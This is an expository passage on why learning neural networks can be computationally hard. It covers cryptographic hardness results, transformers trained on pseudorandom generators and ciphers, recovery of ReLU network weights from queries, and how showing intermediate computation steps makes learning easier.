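| Source | Hidden layers | Inputs | Access | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 6 | Gaussian | queries at real points | decisional Diffie–Hellman |
| Chen and colleagues | some constant | Gaussian | queries at real points | LWE |
| Daniely and Vardi | 3 | Gaussian | random examples | local pseudorandom generators |
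| Chen and colleagues | 2 | Gaussian | random examples | LWR takes slightly more than polynomial time |
| Chen and colleagues | 1 | uniform Boolean | random examples | LWR |
| Li, Zadik and Zampetakis | 1 | Gaussian | random examples with noisy labels | continuous LWE |
| Arunachalam and colleagues | some constant | uniform Boolean | quantum queries | Ring-LWE, for quantum computers |
| Qian | 2 | uniform on a grid | random examples, quantum learner | worst-case lattice problems, for quantum computers |

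### What this means for training

The results in the table allow the hypothesis to be any function that is efficient to evaluate. They therefore rule out learning by any efficient training method, whatever its optimiser, loss function or starting weights. This holds even if the trained network has a different architecture from the target, polynomially more layers and units, and polynomially more training data. Some setting of the weights has zero loss, since the target is itself a network, but no efficient method reliably finds one that predicts nearly as well. A large enough network could still reach zero training error by memorising its data, but it would do poorly on fresh inputs.

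Hard networks can be small compared with their inputs. As with circuits, one can apply a PRF to a few of the n inputs and ignore the others, so even networks with n^0.01 units are hard to learn for large n. Chen and colleagues do, however, cite an algorithm by Chen, Klivans and Meka that learns networks of any depth without biases, under Gaussian inputs. Its running time is a polynomial in the input dimension times a factor that depends only on the network's size and the desired loss, so it is polynomial in the dimension when both are fixed. This factor can be enormous, and the size of the hard networks grows with the dimension.

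When the inputs can have any distribution on Boolean strings, the exponent in the learning time may have to grow with the number of units. Daniely and Vardi prove that, if a specific local generator is secure, learning networks with one hidden layer of k units, for constant k, takes time at least on the order of n^(βk) for some constant β > 0. Under a conjecture of Applebaum and Lovett about this generator, β can be 1/21, so learning a network with 210 units would take time at least on the order of n^10.

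All these theorems concern either the worst choice of weights or weights drawn in a special way. In the networks built from PRFs, the construction fixes most of the weights, and the rest encode a random key. A learner fails for almost every key, but these networks are a tiny fraction of all networks with the same architecture. The theorems therefore don't rule out an algorithm that learns almost all networks with independent random weights. In a separate 2020 result, Daniely and Vardi proved that learning is hard for networks with one hidden layer and weights drawn from some natural distributions. The result assumes that no efficient algorithm can certify that random k-SAT formulas have no solution, and it allows the input distribution to be chosen to make learning hard. None of these results covers weights produced by training on real data.

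## What trained networks learn in practice, and what intermediate steps add

The hardness theorems don't determine how well a particular training method learns a particular family of functions, so researchers also test this directly. One experiment is to train a network on a random number generator's output and check whether it can predict the next number.

### Predicting random number generators

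Many programs that need random-looking numbers, such as simulations, use generators designed for speed instead of security. A linear congruential generator computes each number from the previous one by the rule

x_(t+1) = a·x_t + c mod m.

In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on such sequences. The test sequences used values of a and c absent from training, so the model had to infer the rule from earlier numbers in each sequence. With m fixed at 2^32, a two-layer model reached 100% accuracy once it had seen enough of those numbers. A six-layer model could also predict sequences with unfamiliar moduli, up to 2^16.

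The models exploit a weakness that is easy to see in a small case. With m = 16, a = 5, c = 3 and a starting value of 1, the sequence begins

1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2.

The last binary digit alternates between 1 and 0, the last two digits repeat every four numbers, and the last three repeat every eight. After 2^k numbers, a model can therefore copy the last k digits from the number 2^k places back. Tao and colleagues found that their models do this, and that accuracy jumps each time the sequence length passes a power of 2.

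Algebra needs much less data than the transformers, which need a number of values that grows roughly as m^(1/4). If m is a known power of 2, three values determine any generator of this type that runs through all m values before repeating. In the example, the first two differences are 7 and 3, and 7a = 3 modulo 16 has the single solution a = 5, which gives c = 8 − 5 = 3.

*Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (Tao and Barkeshli, 2025) moved on to permuted congruential generators, one of which is the default in NumPy, a popular Python library. These generators keep x_t hidden and output a shorter number, made by shifting, combining and rotating the bits of x_t. For the largest modulus, 2^22, a network with 52 million parameters was trained on about 5.4 billion 11-bit outputs. It predicted new sequences with over 90% accuracy after seeing about 1,000 outputs. Training from scratch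 failed at this scale. With m = 2^20, a model trained this way was still at 4% accuracy after 75,000 steps, and training succeeded only with the help of smaller moduli.

Across the moduli tested, transformers needed about √m/2 outputs to reach 90% accuracy, where m is the modulus. This number grows exponentially with the number of bits in m, so learning at this rate is not efficient. NumPy's generator has a 128-bit state, so a transformer would need about 2^63 outputs if the same trend held. However, a 2020 attack by Bouillaguet and colleagues recovers that generator's state from 64 outputs when the multiplier a and the modulus m are known, using up to 20,000 hours of processor time.

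These successes don't contradict the hardness theorem, because neither type of generator is cryptographically secure. As *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) recounts, Yao proved that a generator is pseudorandom exactly when no polynomial-time program can predict its next bit noticeably better than by guessing. The linear generators fail this test because their last digit alternates, which makes it predictable.

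A secure generator also rules out this kind of learning, in which a network trains on millions of sequences with other keys before it sees the target. The generator's code is public, so a distinguisher can pick its own keys, produce the same training data and train the same network before it looks at the unknown sequence. If the training takes polynomial time, this is an efficient attack under the standard definition of security.

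### Training on ciphers

Real ciphers are a harder test. With a fixed key, a block cipher such as AES maps each 128-bit block to a 128-bit block. Cryptographers expect this mapping to look like a random function, except that no two inputs share an output. An attacker would need about 2^64 queries to notice that difference.

In *Scalable Neural Cryptanalysis of Block Ciphers in Federated Attack Environments*, Jeong, Park and Moon (2026) trained networks on about a million random inputs and their encryptions under one key, then tested them on new random inputs. Ciphers repeat a scrambling step called a round, so the researchers also tried versions with fewer rounds. The table gives the percentage of output bits that a recurrent network predicted correctly when trained on a single server.

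| Cipher | Block length | Full number of rounds | 1 round | 2 rounds | 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified DES | 16 bits | 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| SPECK32/64 | 32 bits | 22 | 100 | 49.97 | 50.08 |
| DES | 64 bits | 16 | 99.98 | 49.98 | 50.00 |
| AES-128 | 128 bits | 10 | 50.00 | 50.04 | 50.00 |

The perfect score on Simplified DES, a teaching version of DES, shows very little, because a lookup table would have done just as well. A 16-bit block has only 65,536 possible values, so each appeared about 16 times in the training data, and the chance that a given value was missing was about one in nine million.

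The network's failure on one round of AES doesn't show that the function is hard to learn either. The network did no better than chance with a million examples, but Gaussian elimination can learn the function from a few thousand. After one round, each output bit is a sum modulo 2 of at most four unknown terms, each of which depends on a single input byte. A byte has 256 values, so at most 1,024 unknown bits describe all the terms, and each example gives one linear equation in them. Gaussian elimination can solve these equations much as it finds a hidden parity.

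The best evidence that full AES is hard to learn therefore comes from cryptanalysts, who have attacked it for decades with every method they could find. According to *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), the best known attack works on seven of the ten rounds and takes time about 2^99, far too long to carry out. Neural networks have had some success at the easier task of distinguishing a weakened cipher from random data. The survey *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026) reports that they can do this for 13 rounds of the cipher SIMON and 11 rounds of SPECK if the attacker sees encryptions under related keys, but the method doesn't extend to the full ciphers.

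In *Empirical Ciphertext Distinguishability Testing of KEMs and Hybrid Encryption via Deep Learning*, Calderon, Johansson and Günlü (2026) trained networks to tell encryptions of an all-zero message from encryptions of random messages. Accuracy stayed within 0.1 percentage points of 50% for RSA with random padding and for ML-KEM and HQC, two systems designed to resist quantum computers. The networks did find flaws in weaker systems, with 99.9% accuracy when AES reused its counter values every 1,000 messages. Accuracy was only 50.12% to 50.16% on RC4, an old cipher with a slight bias, but with 10 million test messages in each run, even that small advantage is far too large to be luck.

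A score of 50% is weak evidence that a task is hard. In one test, networks were given an unpadded RSA encryption with either the message it encrypts or an unrelated string, and had to classify which it was. They scored between 49.9% and 50.1%, although anyone with the public key can answer almost perfectly by encrypting the string and comparing the result with the ciphertext. The networks had only the ciphertexts and strings, so they were weaker than a learner that can make queries.

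### Recovering a network from its answers

Networks with few layers are much easier to learn than ciphers if the learner can query them at real-valued points. A network of ReLU units is linear except at kinks, where some unit switches on or off, and these kinks reveal the weights. Take the network

f(x_1, x_2) = 3·ReLU(x_1 + 2x_2 − 1) − ReLU(x_1 − x_2 − 4).

A learner moves along the line x_2 = 0 and measures the slope of f in both directions, using three queries near each point.

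| Part of the line | Slope in x_1 and x_2 | Change from the previous part |
|---|---|---|
| x_1 below 1 | 0, 0 | |
| x_1 between 1 and 4 | 3, 6 | 3, 6 |
| x_1 above 4 | 2, 7 | −1, 1 |

At x_1 = 1, f gains 3x_1 + 6x_2 − 3, and at x_1 = 4 it gains −x_1 + x_2 + 4. These are the first and second units, each multiplied by its output weight. The learner can't tell from these changes on which side of its kink each unit is active. But ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, so a wrong guess leaves only a linear error, which the learner can correct with a few more queries.

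*An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* (Daniely and Granot, 2021) uses this trick to recover networks with one hidden layer exactly. With d inputs and k hidden units, the algorithm makes on the order of k·d + k·log(1/δ) queries, which is close to the number of weights. Here δ measures how far the weights are from certain degenerate cases. Changing every weight by a random amount of at most 2^(−d) avoids these cases with overwhelming probability. The algorithm also recovers networks with two hidden layers if the first is no wider than the input and the output always responds to small changes in the first layer's values.

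Without such conditions, a learner can miss kinks that are very close together. An example is

ReLU(x − a) + ReLU(x − a − w) − ReLU(2x − 2a − w),

which is 0 except for a small bump between a and a + w. Finding the bump takes about 1/w queries. Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021), in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, prove that a learner doesn't need to find every unit. Much smaller networks can approximate any cluster of nearly identical units, so one representative of each cluster is enough. Their algorithm achieves small squared loss on every network with one hidden layer under Gaussian inputs. Its running time is polynomial in the number of inputs and units, the size of the weights and the inverse of the desired loss.

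Cryptographers have applied the same ideas to deeper networks. According to *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026), Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov showed in 2020 how to find the weights up to their signs from polynomially many real-valued outputs, but finding the signs took exponential time. Later attacks use only the network's label, such as "dog" or "car". *Normal Alignment* (2026) gives a polynomial-time method for recovering the signs in this setting. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) describes complete attacks on trained networks with four and six hidden layers of 16 units each. The copies agreed with the originals on over 98% of Gaussian inputs, but the attack needs many queries.

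These attacks can fail on units that almost never switch between active and inactive. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) shows that a single unit that is almost always active can block the attack, and that seeing such a unit switch becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper.

Networks built from PRFs completely hide the switching of the units that depend on the key. In the construction that blanks out the ramps, these units switch only on the ramps, where the output is 0. Every visible kink is at a position anyone can compute without the key, and even an exact answer reveals no more than one value of the PRF. The output is also exactly flat over most of the space, whereas Daniely and Granot's result for two hidden layers requires the output to respond to small changes.

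A tiny random change to every weight would remove the degenerate structure, and exact outputs might then reveal the hidden units. But if inputs have bounded size and each answer carries random noise much larger than the effect of the change, no efficient learner could notice the change, so the network would stay hard to learn. Precise answers can therefore matter as much for learning as generic weights. Chen and colleagues (2021) suggest that suitable noise might make it possible to prove that extracting a network is hard.

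### Showing every step

A learner can also receive more than inputs and outputs. Valiant concluded in 1984 that if only simple concepts are learnable, complicated ones must be built up from them. A good teacher, he wrote, would then have to "identify, name, and sequence these intermediate concepts", much as a programmer does. He expected that teaching skills beyond a certain difficulty would require some explicit programming.

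A small circuit shows why this helps. Its gates are g_1 = x_1 XOR x_2 and g_2 = x_3 AND x_4, and its output is g_1 XOR g_2, where XOR is the sum modulo 2. The teacher shows the values of both gates as well as the output.

| Input | g_1 | g_2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1011 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0110 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1101 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0011 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0100 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In these five examples, every gate receives all four combinations of its inputs. A learner that knows how the gates are connected can therefore see what each gate does and compute the output for the other eleven inputs. Without the two middle columns, it would have to find gates that together produce the outputs.

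The difference is much greater in larger circuits, even if the learner doesn't know the connections. Consider a circuit with 100 inputs and 1,000 two-input gates. Each gate computes one of 16 functions of two earlier wires, so each has at most about 9.7 million candidates. A learner that sees every wire can test the candidates for each gate separately. By the counting bound, about 2.8 million examples are enough for all the chosen gates, and therefore the final output, to be correct on at least 99% of inputs, with probability at least 99%. A learner that sees only the output and searches for the whole circuit at once has about 10^6,323 candidates, the product of the numbers for the individual gates.

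In *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, Magen, Joshi and Vardi (2026) prove a version of this for models that write out their steps, as language models do when they reason in text. Their model is a single threshold unit with fixed weights. It reads a string of bits, outputs 1 if their weighted sum is at least 0 and 0 otherwise, appends the result to the string, and repeats. They show that it can simulate any threshold circuit with s gates using on the order of s² steps, after a fixed public procedure rewrites the input.

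The difficulty is that every gate must share the same weights. Each weight applies to the bit a fixed number of places back, so if the unit computes three gates in consecutive steps, the weight from the first gate to the second is also the weight from the second to the third. Spacing the gates so that no two pairs are the same distance apart solves this. For four gates, steps 1, 2, 5 and 7 work, because the six distances between them are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. For s gates, all s(s − 1)/2 pairs must have different distances, so this method always takes on the order of s² steps.

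If the learner sees every bit that the unit writes, it can learn efficiently. Each step gives one linear inequality for the weights: the weighted sum must be at least 0 if the next bit is 1 and negative if it is 0. Linear programming finds, in polynomial time, weights that satisfy all the inequalities. With polynomially many examples, these weights give the right final answer on nearly all new inputs.

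If the learner sees only the final bit, the problem is as hard as breaking a PRF. The unit can simulate the circuits of the GGM construction, so a learner that needed only the final bit would learn those functions. Magen and colleagues therefore need to assume only that one-way functions exist. Joshi and colleagues had studied the same model in 2025, but their simulation grew exponentially with circuit depth, and their hardness result needed a stronger assumption.

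The efficient learner doesn't threaten the security of PRFs, because it needs someone who holds the key to reveal the whole computation. Magen and colleagues also tested the effect of intermediate steps on an ordinary network that sorts small photographs into ten categories. They trained a single ReLU unit on records of all the network's internal values, and it agreed with the network on about 99% of test images.

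### Examples that an efficient process can produce

The distribution-free model requires a learner to succeed under every input distribution, including those that no efficient program can sample from. Blanc and colleagues show that dropping this requirement makes some classes built from PRFs learnable, provided that one-way functions and explicit evasive sets exist.

An explicit evasive set H has more than polynomially many members, and a small circuit can recognise them, but no efficient sampler can produce many different ones. A sampler can always have some members built into its code, so the definition exempts a polynomial-size subset of H for each efficient sampler and requires that the sampler almost never output a member of H outside that subset.

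Each function in the concept class equals a PRF on H and 0 everywhere else. Under the uniform distribution on H, these functions are as hard to learn as the PRF, but no efficient process can supply examples from that distribution. If the examples come from an efficient sampler, a lookup table is enough to learn them. Suppose all but 1% of the probability falls either outside H or on 1,000 members of H. The learner stores the labels in about 37,000 examples and answers 0 for every other input. By the earlier bound for lookup tables, the 1,000 members add at most 1% to its expected error. The remaining 1% of the probability adds at most another 1%, for a total of at most 2%.

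Nobody has proved that explicit evasive sets exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, but Blanc and colleagues prove that they exist if all programs have access to a shared random function. Even so, PRFs defined on all inputs remain hard to learn, because anyone can sample from the uniform distribution by tossing coins. Kearns and Valiant's results based on public-key encryption are also unaffected, since Eve can efficiently generate the examples they use herself.
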